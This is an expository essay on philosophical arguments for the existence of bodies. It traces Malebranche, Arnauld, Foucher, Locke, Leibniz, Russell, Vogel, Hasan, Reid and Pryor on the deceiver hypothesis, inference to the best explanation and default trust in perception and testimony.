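Malebranche writes in the Elucidation that to be fully convinced that bodies exist, we need to demonstrate that there is a God, that he is no deceiver, and that he has assured us that he created bodies. He does not find this last point proved in Descartes. Our inclination to believe in bodies would amount to such an assurance if God gave it to us to inform us about what exists. But Malebranche holds that God joined us to our bodies through the senses to keep us alive and healthy, so the senses present things according to their bearing on our health, not as they are in themselves.

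In the *Dialogues on Metaphysics and Religion*, Malebranche gives colour as an example. Differences of colour mark the boundaries of things, so we can pick out countless objects at a glance, with their sizes, shapes and positions. This perception is exactly right for survival, but it is very confused and inadequate for anything else.

*On an Argument for the Existence of Bodies* concludes that if our inclination to believe in bodies is wholly practical, we cannot infer that God intended us to believe that they really exist. He might have given us a fiction that makes life easier. In the same way, a passenger who infers from a map of the underground railway that the stations are evenly spaced cannot accuse the designer of lying, because the designer drew the map to show people where to change trains.

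The comparison also exposes a weakness in the argument. An instinct for keeping bodies alive would be no use to minds without bodies, just as the map would be no use without a railway. Malebranche's claim that God gave us senses to preserve our bodies therefore assumes that we have bodies, so he cannot ask someone who doubts all bodies to accept it.

Malebranche can still argue that the senses, whatever their purpose, were not made for accuracy. He thinks reason can show this by examining the idea of matter, which contains no heat or colour, and this does not require assuming that bodies exist. The argument is enough to make it uncertain whether God meant our inclination to believe in bodies as an assurance that they exist. But it does not explain why God would give minds that inclination in a world without bodies, and Arnauld could fairly press him on this.

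*On an Argument for the Existence of Bodies* nevertheless favors Malebranche's position over Arnauld's here. If God is not a deceiver, the faculties he gave us must be able to reach the truth, but it does not follow that they will reach it easily or that any particular belief is certain. This seems right about the shape of a distant tower, but it is less convincing about bodies in general, because if there were none, it is hard to say which of our faculties would ever let us find out.

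### Natural revelation and what Malebranche concedes

Malebranche counts sensation as one of the "two kinds of revelation" named in the heading of *Dialogue VI*. This startles Aristes, who thinks that when someone sticks a pin in him, he learns that he has a body by feeling it. Theodore replies that God produces the pain, and in doing so reveals what is happening in the body. He argues that the pin does not pour pain into the hole it makes, and that the soul does not produce a pain it does not want.

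Theodore calls a revelation natural when it follows general laws that we know, such as the laws by which God gives us sensations when certain changes occur in our bodies. He calls it supernatural, as with Scripture, when God acts by laws unknown to us or makes a particular decision outside the general laws. Both kinds are true in themselves, but people have been liable to misread natural revelations since Adam sinned.

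Adam could rely on his senses. According to Theodore, he knew that God alone acted on his mind, and always in the same way in the same circumstances. He also controlled his animal spirits, the fine fluid that physiologists of the time thought ran through the brain and nerves. If his brain changed without his willing it, he could tell that something outside him had occasioned the change, so he never mistook a phantom for a real thing. We no longer control our animal spirits, and in a dream or a fever they stir the brain when no object is present. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malebranche thought we keep a trace of Adam's power, which we notice when we are too deep in thought for anything around us to interrupt.

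So Adam could have ruled himself out as the source of his sensations, as Descartes also tried to do, but we cannot. Yet at the end of section 7 Theodore concedes that he sees no good reason to doubt that bodies exist. He may be wrong about a particular body, because God keeps to his general laws even when they produce a phantom. But his sensations are so coherent and well ordered that it seems certain to him that God would have to want to deceive us if none of them were true.

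Malebranche concludes that there are bodies, since God cannot want to deceive anyone. He reaches Arnauld's conclusion by much the same route, starting from the order in our experience as well as from our inclination to believe. In the Elucidation, he similarly admits that we might say God deceived us if we went wrong while using our faculties properly. He can still refuse to call the result a demonstration, because he does not claim it is as clear as a truth of arithmetic that God would be a deceiver if there were no bodies. Theodore must think that some of Aristes's doubt remains, because he immediately offers him something that will free him from it entirely.

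### The appeal to faith

Malebranche rests belief in bodies on faith. The Elucidation says that God obliges the mind to assent in two ways, by evidence and by faith, and that we lack evidence for bodies. In section 8, Theodore starts from appearances. Whether or not bodies exist, he seems to see people, read books and hear preachers, and only God can give him these experiences. One of the books is the New Testament, where he reads about miracles, the resurrection of Christ and the founding of the church. He compares these stories with what he knows of history, the prophecies of the Old Testament, the idea of God and the holiness of Christian morality, and is led to believe. Faith then teaches him that God created heaven and earth and that Scripture is a divine book. Since Scripture describes thousands of created things, the people and books he began with turn out to be real. Given faith,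 he says, the existence of bodies is absolutely demonstrated.

Malebranche's appeal to Scripture to establish that bodies exist seems circular. He raises this objection himself in the Elucidation, citing St Paul's remark that faith comes by hearing (*fides ex auditu*). People learn Scripture by hearing it or reading it in books, so if they cannot rely on their senses for the existence of bodies, they apparently cannot rely on Scripture either. He answers that the appearance of Scripture is enough. In his view, only God can present the appearance of prophets, books and miracles to the mind, and God is no deceiver, so what we learn from these appearances is certain even before we assume that any real paper or ink exists.

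This answers the charge of circularity, because someone can learn from a book how paper is made, and believe it on the author's authority, without first checking what the book is printed on. But the reader must know who the author is. On Malebranche's theory, God also produces the appearance of every fable and forged document, and of the scriptures of religions that Malebranche rejects, so God's producing an appearance does not show that he vouches for its content.

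Theodore picks out the Bible by his comparisons with history and morality, and he admits that he believes without an absolutely rigorous proof. He says it would be imprudent to refuse the greatest authority available on matters that we cannot examine with geometrical rigour, for lack of time or other reasons. This is a sensible defence of believing Scripture, but an ordinary person could defend trusting the senses in much the same way. The assent that leads Theodore to faith also looks free by the test that Malebranche applied to the belief in bodies. A believer may answer that faith is a gift from God, whose certainty does not come from weighing reasons. That would settle the matter for those who have faith, but everyone else would still have to rely on the probable argument.

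### The reply to Arnauld

Malebranche answered Arnauld's *On True and False Ideas* with a book in 1684. He was still publishing replies in 1704, ten years after Arnauld's death, according to the bibliography in Fontana's edition of the *Entretiens sur la Métaphysique et sur la Religion* (1922).

Le Vasseur, whose short biography of Malebranche appeared with the 1695 translation of the *Search*, gives a partisan account of how the dispute with Arnauld began. He says that Arnauld admired Malebranche until he read the *Treatise of Nature and Grace* (1680), which contradicted his own views on divine grace. Le Vasseur claims that Arnauld then attacked Malebranche's theory of ideas to make him look ridiculous, though he had known about the theory for years without objecting. According to Le Vasseur, Malebranche's 1684 reply proved that Arnauld had either disguised the theory or failed to understand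 it.

Malebranche's appeal to faith makes Arnauld's argument from conversation harder for him to resist. If God can assure him that there is a material world through words he seems to read in Scripture, then God might also assure him that a friend has a body through words he seems to hear from the friend. Malebranche can reply by distinguishing two kinds of revelation. The friend's words reach him under the same general laws that produce voices in dreams, whereas God gave Scripture by a special act in order to teach. But only someone who already accepts that Scripture is supernatural can use this reply, and Theodore's reasons for accepting that fell short of a rigorous proof.

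In Malebranche's *Dialogues*, Aristes gives an argument much like Arnauld's after Theodore remarks that Aristes did not need all this reasoning to be sure they were together. Aristes says he is certain that Theodore is there because Theodore tells him things that nobody else would tell him and that he would never tell himself. He immediately weakens the argument by adding, as a compliment, that he is so fond of Theodore that he meets him everywhere, and that if his affection grew any stronger he might not be able to tell the true Theodore from a false one. Theodore scolds him for flattery and does not discuss the argument. But the compliment raises a real difficulty, because people who dream of a friend can be surprised by what the friend says.

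### Foucher and Desgabets on extension

The sceptic Simon Foucher attacked Malebranche on this subject years before Arnauld did. He published a critique of *The Search after Truth* in 1675, apparently without realising that he had read only the first half. Robert Desgabets, a Benedictine monk who took himself to be following Descartes, answered Foucher the same year, and Foucher replied in 1679. In *Foucher/Desgabets*, Ott (2020) translates the main parts of the exchange.

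Malebranche wrote that extension, shape and motion ordinarily exist outside us when we see them, although this is very difficult to prove. Foucher complained that Malebranche was excusing himself from proving one of the most important things a seeker after truth would want to know. Ott separates the question of whether our sensations have any cause outside us from the question of whether that cause is extended. Foucher was willing to grant an outside cause, but he wanted to know how the followers of Descartes could tell that it had length, breadth and depth.

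The followers of Descartes held that colours exist only in the soul. Foucher objected that when he sees a red square, he perceives its size and shape together with its colour, and that he perceives extension by touch as well as by sight. If the senses acquaint us only with states of our own soul, he argued, then the extension we perceive is in the soul as much as the red is. The Cartesians could not say that extension is in both the soul and bodies, because their philosophy depended on soul and matter having no properties in common.

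Foucher had put this to the physicist Jacques Rohault, who replied that we know extension by reasoning, since objects act on us at different points and so must be extended. Foucher answered with a dilemma. If whatever acts at different points must be extended, then the soul is extended, because it acts at different points on the organs of the body. Rohault could not accept that. But if a thing can act at different points without being extended, then Rohault could not conclude that objects are extended.

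Malebranche replied briefly in 1675 that he had been attacking mistakes about colours and other sensible qualities and had not tried to prove that there is extension. Desgabets thought such a proof was possible. He held that our simplest thoughts, before we add any judgement to them, always match something real, because God causes whatever is positive in them and falsehood is only a defect that we introduce. Similarly, a portrait owes its likeness to the painter's skill and its faults to a lack of skill. Ott explains that this principle is less extravagant than it sounds. It implies that there is extended matter, though not that there are golden mountains, because "golden mountain" combines several thoughts in a judgement.

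Desgabets added that God would be a deceiver if we still went wrong when we were awake and examined a thing with several senses. He did not accept that the Fall had spoiled this evidence. In his view, the Fall took away much of our light, but what remains is real, just as a poor man's shirt is a real shirt. He replied to the dilemma that the different points are in the nerves, and that the soul judges size from what the nerves transmit, as when we hold a stone in both hands.

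In 1679 Foucher answered that the question had not been about the nerves. An extended nerve can receive blows at different points, but the soul is what perceives, and Desgabets had not explained how an unextended soul perceives a shape, whether the shape is in the brain or in a stone. Foucher also asked why God would be a deceiver if our senses misled us about extension, when Desgabets did not call him one for letting them mislead us about colour. Perhaps, Foucher suggested, God gave us senses only for judging what effects objects can have on us. Anyone who used them to judge more than that would then be responsible for his own error, like a man who sees a stick in water and decides that it is bent.

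Malebranche asked much the same question of Descartes in the Elucidation, but he did not accept that perceived extension might be only a state of the soul. In his theory, the idea of extension is in God, who used it as the pattern for making bodies. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this idea cannot misrepresent what bodies are like, although the idea gives no evidence that any bodies exist.

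## The case that probable evidence is enough

Malebranche granted that reason supplies a good argument for the existence of bodies, but not a demonstration, and he relied on faith to make up the difference. Others held that the evidence for bodies is already about as good as evidence for a matter of fact can be, and that it is a mistake to ask for a demonstration as well.

Arnauld and Nicole give a classic statement of this attitude towards the end of the *Logic*. They say we should be content with moral certainty when we cannot have metaphysical certainty. If we cannot have even moral certainty but still have to take a side, we should take the more probable one. In the last chapter, they discuss people who are terrified of thunder, estimate that lightning kills at most one person in two million, and hold that we should fear a harm in proportion to its probability as well as its size.

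A person who stops believing in bodies because a deceiver is possible is rather like a person who hides from thunder for fear of being killed by lightning. Arnauld did not make this comparison, since he thought he could demonstrate that bodies exist, but a reader who doubts his demonstration can make it. The comparison is limited because Arnauld and Nicole can call death by lightning rare on the evidence of many storms and few such deaths, whereas nobody can count deceived and undeceived minds. Anyone who calls the deceiver improbable must find a reason either in what experience is like or in the deceiver hypothesis itself. In the seventeenth century, John Locke and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz looked mainly at what experience is like.

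### Locke on knowledge through the senses

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke recognises two full grades of knowledge: intuition, by which we see at once that white is not black, and demonstration. In book IV, chapter 2, section 14, he adds a lesser grade, "sensitive" knowledge of the existence of particular things outside us, which he says goes beyond bare probability without reaching the certainty of the other two. He relies on the difference anyone can notice between looking at the sun by day and thinking about it at night, or between tasting wormwood and remembering the taste.

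In chapter 11 he gives four further reasons. People who lack a sense organ never have the sensations that belong to it, and the organ cannot produce them alone, or our eyes would produce colours in the dark. We can put aside a memory, but we cannot refuse a sensation. Heat and hunger hurt when we feel them but not when we remember them. Finally, the senses support one another, so someone who doubts whether he sees a fire can put his hand in it.

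Locke's best example is the page he is writing on. He can tell beforehand how the paper will look in the next moment, but the letters appear only if he moves his pen; wishing for them is not enough. Once he has written them, he cannot wish them away, and another person who reads them aloud will make the sounds he planned.

Each reason is weak by itself. Descartes, for example, had already pointed out that dreams come unbidden. But a single sheet of paper with ink on it would explain what Locke sees, why he can't change it by wishing, and the other person's voice. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, cites J. L. Mackie and James Cornman as interpreting Locke this way, as arguing that bodies are the best explanation of our experiences. This reading makes good sense of the four reasons. It fits less well with Locke's claim to have more than probability,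 and he offers the reasons only to confirm an assurance that he thinks the senses already give us.

Locke knew that a sceptic could call all our experience a dream. He answers that if everything is a dream, arguments are of no use, and that being in a fire is plainly different from dreaming of it. If the sceptic denies even this difference, Locke replies that we still find that pleasure or pain follows when certain things touch us, and that this is as much certainty as our condition needs. He says that someone who accepted nothing but demonstration in ordinary life would be sure only of "perishing quickly".

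Locke shows only that believing in bodies serves us well, which the sceptic never denied. A deceiver could also make his victim's fingers burn, and the victim would have just as much reason to keep them out of the flame, even though he was wrong about what the flame was.

Locke also limits sensitive knowledge to what we are sensing at the time. If he saw a man a minute ago and is now alone, he cannot be certain that the man still exists. He thinks it highly probable that millions of people exist while he writes alone, but he does not call this knowledge. So on Locke's account, most of our beliefs about bodies, including those in the next room, are only probable. A defender of probable evidence can fairly say that if we accept probability about nearly every particular body, we should be able to accept it about whether bodies exist at all. The sceptic will answer that we judge whether the absent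 man still exists by our past experience of people, which is also in doubt.

### Leibniz's tests for real phenomena

Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, took up the question in a short paper, *On the Method of Distinguishing Real from Imaginary Phenomena*. The editor of his later note on dreams, *De somniorum miranda natura*, dates the paper to between about 1683 and the winter of 1684–85. Arnauld and Malebranche began their public quarrel in the same years.

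Leibniz first considers what we can tell from a phenomenon alone, meaning anything that appears to us. A real phenomenon is vivid, with strong enough light, colour or warmth. It is varied, so we can keep examining it part by part and with several senses, whereas dream images tend to dissolve when we study them. It is also coherent, in that its parts make sense together, perhaps through one fairly simple hypothesis that covers them all, and behave as similar things have behaved before. Leibniz says that if we saw men riding through the air on hippogriffs, we would wonder whether we were awake.

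He then compares the phenomenon with what comes before and after it. Agreement with the whole course of our lives counts for a great deal, and for more if other people say that the same thing fits their experience. He thinks the most powerful test, which is enough by itself, is success in predicting future phenomena from past and present ones. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse years ahead and then sees it happen on the predicted day has evidence of this kind.

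Leibniz admits that passing all of these tests does not demonstrate that a phenomenon is real. It gives the highest probability, or moral certainty, but one can still suppose without contradiction that the phenomenon is unreal. He concludes that no argument, including an appeal to God's truthfulness, can demonstrate absolutely that bodies exist.

The tests are good at distinguishing between experiences within a life. They expose most dreams, because most dreams are vague or disconnected from what came before. But if a deceiver supplied a whole orderly life, it would pass every test, including prediction, since eclipses would occur when astronomers said they would. Leibniz recognizes this, and writes that even if our whole life were a dream, he would call it real enough, provided that it never deceived us when we used our reason well.

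This concession is less of a problem for Leibniz than it would be for Arnauld. Adams (1983), in *Phenomenalism and Corporeal Substance in Leibniz*, explains that for Leibniz nothing ultimately exists except simple substances with their perceptions and appetites, so bodies can only be constructions out of these. If Leibniz is right, a table that passes every test may be as real as any table can be. But most people think the table would still be there if nobody perceived anything, and Leibniz's tests are not enough to support that belief.

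In one of the excerpts collected in *Principles of Metaphysical Certainty* (2025), Leibniz says that God creates economically by making few separate decrees, just as a scientist theorises economically by assuming few basic principles. He says this is why astronomers always prefer the simplest system. In another excerpt, he says that some hypotheses account for so many phenomena, so easily, that we can take them for certain. This applies to hypotheses about where our experiences come from as well as to hypotheses about the planets.

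### Inference to the best explanation

In an inference to the best explanation, we argue from some facts to the hypothesis that would explain them better than its rivals. For example, someone who wakes to find the pavement wet, the gutters running and drops on every parked car concludes that it rained in the night. Neighbours with hoses could have produced the same scene, but we would then have to suppose a separate cause for each wet thing and a reason for all the hosing.

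Bertrand Russell applies this kind of reasoning to physical objects in the second chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He concedes that we can never strictly prove that anything exists beyond ourselves and our experiences, and that supposing the whole of life is a dream involves no logical absurdity. But he sees no reason to think that it is a dream, and he thinks the ordinary view that objects exist independently of us explains our experience more simply.

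Russell illustrates this with a cat that appears first in one part of a room and then in another. If the cat is real, it walked through the places between, but if there are only appearances of a cat, it was never anywhere Russell did not see it and it sprang up in the new spot. The cat also gets hungry between meals, whether or not he is watching. He says it would be odd for its appetite to grow as fast while it did not exist as while it did, and a patch of colour cannot be hungry at all.

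Chalmers's *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* names Russell as the standard example of this approach to the evil demon. *Skeptical Thoughts Concerning Explanationism and Skepticism* (Littlejohn 2014) lists three features of experience that later defenders want to explain. Experiences from a single sense are regular and coherent, experiences from different senses agree with one another, and objects usually appear where and how we expect them to. A good explanation of these features should be simple, leave few questions unanswered, suggest further explanatory hypotheses, and fit with whatever else we are justified in believing.

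Russell's example of the cat works against someone who says that there are only appearances, because that person cannot say what happened while Russell was out of the room. It does not work against a sceptic who supposes a deceiver, because the deceiver can record how long the cat has gone without food and produce a hungry-looking cat at the right time. This explanation would have the same structure as the ordinary one, with the deceiver's record in place of the cat.

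### Real places and their stand-ins

Jonathan Vogel takes this difficulty seriously in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?* (2019), where he imagines twins, Homer and Rex, who are alike down to the last molecule. Someone who sees Homer cannot tell by looking that he is not Rex, and so without other information does not know which twin he is. The sceptic says that we likewise do not know whether our experiences come from physical objects or from a deceiver. Learning that Rex was abroad would show that the twin was Homer, but we cannot get comparable information about the deceiver.

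Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, looked for a difference between the ordinary explanation and the deceiver explanation themselves, and Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, sets out the argument in detail. Suppose a woman in a car park sees a van in the last free space and watches a car try to pull in beside it and stop short. On the ordinary view, the van and the car have shapes and places. The van fills the space, so the car cannot be there too. This explanation needs no added law of nature, because two distinct things cannot be in the same place at once.

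Now suppose that a computer gives a brain the same experience. There is no van or car, only a file representing each. Files don't occupy parking spaces, so some other property, perhaps a magnetic pattern on a disc, has to represent a vehicle's place. For the woman's experience to be the same, no two vehicle files may ever have the same pattern. But nothing about files prevents two of them from sharing a pattern, just as booking software can sell one parking space to two drivers unless its programmer rules this out. The computer story therefore needs an added law that the ordinary story doesn't. Vogel holds that, other things being equal, an explanation with fewer such added laws is better, so we should prefer the ordinary one.

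Hasan questions the example. If vehicles consist of particles, they may be unable to occupy the same place only because of the forces between them, and those forces could have been different. Vogel can use a geometric example instead. Driving from the entrance to the exit by way of the ticket machine can never be shorter than driving straight there. Real distances necessarily work this way, but the computer's stand-ins for distance need yet another law to do so.

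A demon who pictures the whole car park in his mind causes more trouble, because he cannot picture a detour that is shorter than the straight line. His thoughts therefore obey geometry without any added law. Kevin McCain, defending Vogel, replies that the demon must still choose this picture and stick to it, and that he might have done neither. Hasan does not think this is enough, because the real car park might also have been laid out differently and also happens to stay put, which leaves the two explanations equally good so far.

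Hasan tries to break the tie between the ordinary explanation and the deceiver by appealing to shape and to the demon's motives. As the woman walks round the van, its long side seems to shrink and its front to widen. One unchanging shape explains all these views, because geometry determines how a box looks from each position. A computer that stored every view would need a separate link between each position and its view. It could avoid this by calculating the views from a model of the scene, as video games do, but then it would contain a representation of space and be much like the demon.

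Having only one mind in it does not make the demon hypothesis simpler, because the demon needs a thought for every van, wall and wheel. He also needs a lasting intention to use these thoughts to produce the woman's experiences, and nothing in a real car park corresponds to that intention. If the sceptic drops the intention and says that the thoughts cause her experiences directly, Hasan asks why she sees the front of the van but never the inside of its engine or the far side of the moon, since the demon is thinking of all of them. On the ordinary view, she sees only what affects her eyes.

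The sceptic has a reply that Hasan does not consider. The demon could also imagine the woman's body, including its eyes and brain, and her experiences could depend on the imagined brain by the same rule that links real brains to experiences on the ordinary view. That would explain why she sees only the front of the van, without appealing to any intention to deceive. The sceptic's story would then add only the demon himself to the ordinary one. The ordinary view is still simpler, since a world that exists is simpler than the same world in somebody's imagination, but its advantage is smaller than the clumsy computer made it seem.

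The more closely the stand-ins copy the world, the less clear it is that they deceive anyone. Chalmers argues that most of our claims about the world are about structure, meaning how things are related and what they cause. On his view, if the computer's files have exactly the relations that we believe vans and parking spaces have, then vans and parking spaces exist, and they consist of computation at a deeper level than physics has reached. He does not rely on Leibniz's belief that bodies are phenomena, but he reaches a similar conclusion, that a well enough ordered illusion is mostly true. If he is right, the sceptic must give up most of the deception to make the deceiver explanation match the ordinary one.

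### Whether simplicity is a sign of truth

All of this assumes that a simpler explanation is more likely to be true. But people might prefer simple explanations because they are easier to remember, teach and calculate with. If that is the only reason, the demon's extra intention makes the deceiver hypothesis less convenient but no less probable.

Leibniz believed that God prefers to produce much from few decrees, which would make a simple hypothesis more likely to be the one God carried out. But this reasoning again depends on a premise about God's character, which the appeal to probable evidence was meant to avoid.

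A defence of simplicity has to come from reasoning that does not depend on observation. The frequent success of simpler theories in science cannot provide one, because our evidence of it consists of observations of planets, gases and animals, all of which a deceiver could have produced. We could use this evidence against him only if we already knew that he did not exist.

Bradley describes one such defence, taken from Michael Huemer. Anything we want to explain has a simplest theory but no most complicated one, because we can always add another part. The probabilities of these rival theories cannot add up to more than 1, so they cannot all be equal, and they must eventually shrink as the theories grow more complicated. But they need not shrink from the start, since moderately complicated theories could be the most probable. Bradley answers that it would be arbitrary to give the highest probability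 to any theory but the simplest.

Bradley accepts this reasoning for the sake of argument but finds that it supports less than its defenders want. He imagines an endless series of worlds. In the first, nobody ever builds a convincing simulation. In the second, somebody does, and in the third, the inhabitants of that simulation build another inside it, and so on. The first world is the simplest and so more probable than any other single world, but the others together are more probable than the first, just as the favourite in a horse race can be more likely to lose than to win. Hasan agrees that a belief must be more probable than its negation to be justified, and claims only to have shown that the ordinary view is much better than the traditional deceiver stories. The actual probabilities depend on how quickly probability falls as theories become more complicated, which Huemer's reasoning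 does not settle.

Another reply is that if we stop favouring simple theories, we can't keep many of our other beliefs either. The same evidence always fits countless theories, including absurd ones, and we dismiss the neighbours with hoses for the same kind of reason that we dismiss the demon. Bradley adds that if there are no rational limits on our starting probabilities, someone who starts with wild enough ones can end up believing anything on any evidence, which would threaten much more than our belief in bodies.

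That reply works against a sceptic who trusts ordinary reasoning and objects only to belief in bodies. Hasan acknowledges that he is arguing only with this sceptic, whom Vogel calls "domestic". The reply does not show that simplicity is a sign of truth, and a more thorough sceptic can accept that our conclusions about the hoses and the demon are either both justified or both unjustified. Bradley quotes James Beebe's verdict that defenders of the whole approach might succeed if they can explain how we know, without relying on experience, which hypotheses are more probable than others. That leaves a lot to explain, but no more for belief in bodies than for any other conclusion that goes beyond the evidence.

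### Whether belief in bodies needs an inference

Hardly anyone compares explanations before believing that they have hands. Russell writes that we find our belief in an external world in ourselves as soon as we begin to reflect, rather than reaching it by argument. He thinks we may keep this instinctive belief because it leads to no difficulties and helps to organise our experience. For him, comparing explanations is a way to test a belief we already hold.

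Littlejohn thinks the modern version demands more. If we reject the deceiver because experience has been regular over time, then a single glance at our hands doesn't entitle us to believe they exist, since one glance can't show regularity over time. Most people think a glance is enough. A defender can reply that it is enough only for someone with years of orderly experience, which everyone likely to raise the question has.

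This reply relies on memory, because we can cite the regularity of past experience only if we remember it correctly. In Littlejohn's version of the story, the scientists plant false memories in the brain as well as false sensations, so their victim might have existed for only five minutes and seem to remember forty years of cats behaving normally. A defender would have to treat present memories as something else to explain, and argue that a real past explains them better than the scientists' interference does.

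Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, thinks the defenders have already conceded too much. The familiar sceptical stories all offer a hypothetical explanation of our experiences, and he argues that this misleads us into treating our perceptual beliefs as a competing explanation that has to be better than the sceptic's. In his view, perception justifies those beliefs without our having to infer them as the best explanation, so a rival explanation should not put them in doubt.

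## The case for trusting appearances and testimony by default

In 1764 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid defended a view much like Reynolds's. He held that we are right to believe our senses without inferring anything, and right to believe other people in much the same way.

Derek Brookes's introduction to Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (1997) explains how Reid came to this view. Reid had once accepted George Berkeley's philosophy, including its denial of a material world. He assumed, as most philosophers then did, that the mind is directly aware only of its own ideas or sensations. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) persuaded him that this assumption leads to scepticism. Sensations are nothing like bodies, so we cannot infer bodies from them as we infer like causes from like effects. We cannot appeal to the good record of the senses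 either, because anyone checking that a feeling of hardness usually comes from a hard object has to find the objects by touch or sight. Reid accepted this reasoning and eventually concluded that the assumption behind it was false.

### Reid on trusting the senses

According to Reid, perceiving a tree involves a conception of its form and a belief that it exists now. In the *Inquiry*, as printed in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he says that this belief does not come from reasoning and compares it to an axiom. He can demonstrate neither that two quantities equal to a third are equal to each other nor that the tree exists, but he finds both beliefs irresistible. All reasoning has to start from what Reid calls first principles. Reasoning about what exists starts from perceptions, as mathematics starts from axioms.

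A sceptic may object that only reason can judge what is true. Reid asks why he should trust reason more than perception, when both came "out of the same shop". A maker who gave him one faulty faculty could have given him another. The question is awkward for Descartes, who used reason to prove that God is no deceiver and then used God to vindicate the senses. Brookes puts this as a dilemma. If Descartes may rely on reason before showing that it is reliable, he needs some ground for not treating the senses the same way. If he may not, he cannot use reason to prove that God exists.

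Descartes could answer that we cannot doubt a demonstration while we attend to it, but he managed to doubt the fire while sitting in front of it. Reid would deny that anyone really manages to doubt a fire in front of him. He compares even the greatest sceptic, struggling against his senses, to a man swimming against a torrent, who will tire and be carried down it with everyone else.

William Hamilton, who edited Reid's works in the nineteenth century, objects in a footnote that people believe in bodies only because they believe they perceive them directly. If our natural belief that we perceive bodies directly is false, he argues, it is absurd to rely on our natural belief that they exist. Reid does hold that we perceive a tree itself, but he also thinks that a sensation comes first and serves as a sign of the tree. Schulthess argues that this departs from the direct contact with objects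 that Reid set out to defend.

Some sceptics might distrust reason as well as the senses. Reid gives them three reasons why he still believes in physical objects. First, he cannot give up the belief. Second, giving it up would be imprudent even if he could, because he would break his nose against a post and end up in a madhouse. Third, he trusted his senses for years before he knew enough logic to doubt them, and looking back, he does not find that they deceived him.

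These three reasons would not persuade someone who suspects a deceiver. A belief can be false even if people can't give it up or it keeps them out of trouble. The appeal to past success depends on what Reid remembers perceiving, and he had agreed that this kind of support is circular. But Reid doesn't need any of the three, because his main claim is that belief in bodies needs no supporting reason.

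Reid also brings in God, but at a later stage than Arnauld. Arnauld needed the premise that God is no deceiver before reason could make him certain that bodies exist. Reid says that he first trusted his senses by instinct, and now also trusts them because he has experienced God's care. According to Schulthess, however, Reid relies on the Creator to guarantee our faculties when he explains how our thoughts can match an independent world. If that guarantee were necessary, Reid would face his own question of why he should trust reason over perception when both came out of the same shop, since he could learn of a Creator only by using those faculties.

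### Reid on trusting what people say

Reid believes that the senses and other people inform us in similar ways. A sensation is a sign of a body and a word is a sign of a thought, and in both cases the mind passes from the sign to a belief. *Reid on Testimony and Perception* (2020) describes how he uses this similarity to defend the senses. He argues that because we should trust testimony unless we have reason to think it untrustworthy, we should trust the senses on the same terms.

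Words raise a problem that sensations do not, because speakers can choose what to say. That people have used words in certain ways in the past does not guarantee that they will do so tomorrow. A promise to speak truthfully would not help, because we would already have to trust the speaker to rely on it, and as Reid says, no sensible person takes a man's own word for his honesty.

Thomas Reid concludes that God has given people two instincts that fit together. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth and to use words to convey what we really think. Reid says that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. He compares speaking the truth to eating, which we would do from appetite even if it served no purpose, and lying to taking a nauseous medicine, which people do only for some purpose. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others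 tell us. It is unlimited in small children until they encounter deceit, and it stays fairly strong throughout life.

Reid has a good argument that credulity is not learned. If people came to trust testimony by reasoning from experience, small children would believe nobody, and the most experienced adults would be the most trusting, because they would have found the most reasons to trust. In fact children are the most trusting, and experience makes people more careful. Reid adds that children who believed nothing without a reason could not be taught, so they would never acquire the knowledge needed to judge a witness.

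Reid's principle of credulity, an instinct to believe what others tell us, explains why we trust people, but we could have that instinct even if speakers usually lied. It is a good guide only if most speakers are truthful, so Reid also needs the principle of veracity, a natural tendency to tell the truth. He supports it by observing that he feels no motive when he tells the truth on ordinary occasions, and that children keep to the truth "invariably" before they are old enough to be influenced by morality or policy. The claim about children is questionable, and both observations come from experience, so they cannot show that trust was reasonable before anyone had made them.

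Reid does not think adults should trust everyone equally. They learn to suspect some reports and to rely on others more than instinct alone would justify, for example when several disinterested witnesses agree and could not have colluded. Experience weakens our trust in people, because we discover that some of them lie, but it strengthens our trust in the senses, because the laws of nature are constant. Reid even denies that the senses ever deceive us. Someone fooled by a mirror has misread a sign that always follows the same optical laws, and children soon learn to read it. But a deceiver who could pass Leibniz's tests would earn the same trust.

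### Pryor's dogmatism

The best-known present-day version of default trust in the senses is James Pryor's, in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000). He calls it dogmatism, although he is a fallibilist who thinks that perception never makes us certain. He starts from G. E. Moore's notorious proof of the external world. Moore said, in effect, "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He admitted that he could not prove that he had hands, but claimed to know it. Pryor wants to explain how we can be justified in believing such a thing without an argument that a sceptic would accept.

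Pryor holds that whenever we have an experience in which something appears to be so, that experience gives us immediate, prima facie justification for believing it. "Immediate" means that the justification does not rest on justification for believing anything else. A driver who sees her fuel gauge at empty is justified in believing that she is out of fuel, but not immediately, because her justification rests partly on what she knows about gauges. If it looks to her as if there is a light ahead, she needs no such background knowledge to be justified in believing there is one. Pryor restricts his claim to what experience represents in this basic way. This excludes seeming to see a policeman, which we do only because we seem to see a figure in a blue coat and know how the police dress.

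"Prima facie" means that the justification is sufficient unless there is a defeater. If a wall looks red, a defeater could be the painter's statement that he painted it white, or the discovery that a red lamp is shining on it or that a drug is affecting one's eyes. Pryor counts only ordinary evidence, the kind a scientist or the man in the street would use, so a philosopher's remark that a demon could be producing the experience is not a defeater.

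Pryor then restates the sceptic's argument in what he considers its most effective form.

1. Any justification we have for believing that no demon is deceiving us rests partly on perception.
2. Perception justifies a belief only if we have independent justification for believing that no demon is deceiving us.
3. So perception never justifies our beliefs.

If both premises are true, each kind of justification has to come before the other, so we can have neither. Descartes and Vogel would both reject step 1, since neither relies on perceptual beliefs to rule out the demon. Pryor grants step 1 for the sake of argument and rejects step 2. If an experience as of a hand immediately justifies us in believing that there is a hand, we do not first need justification for ruling out the demon.

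Like Reynolds, Pryor denies that we have to infer from our experiences that bodies exist. Having the experience is enough to justify the belief, even if the person doesn't notice the experience. He also distinguishes being justified from being able to show that one is. He quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it.

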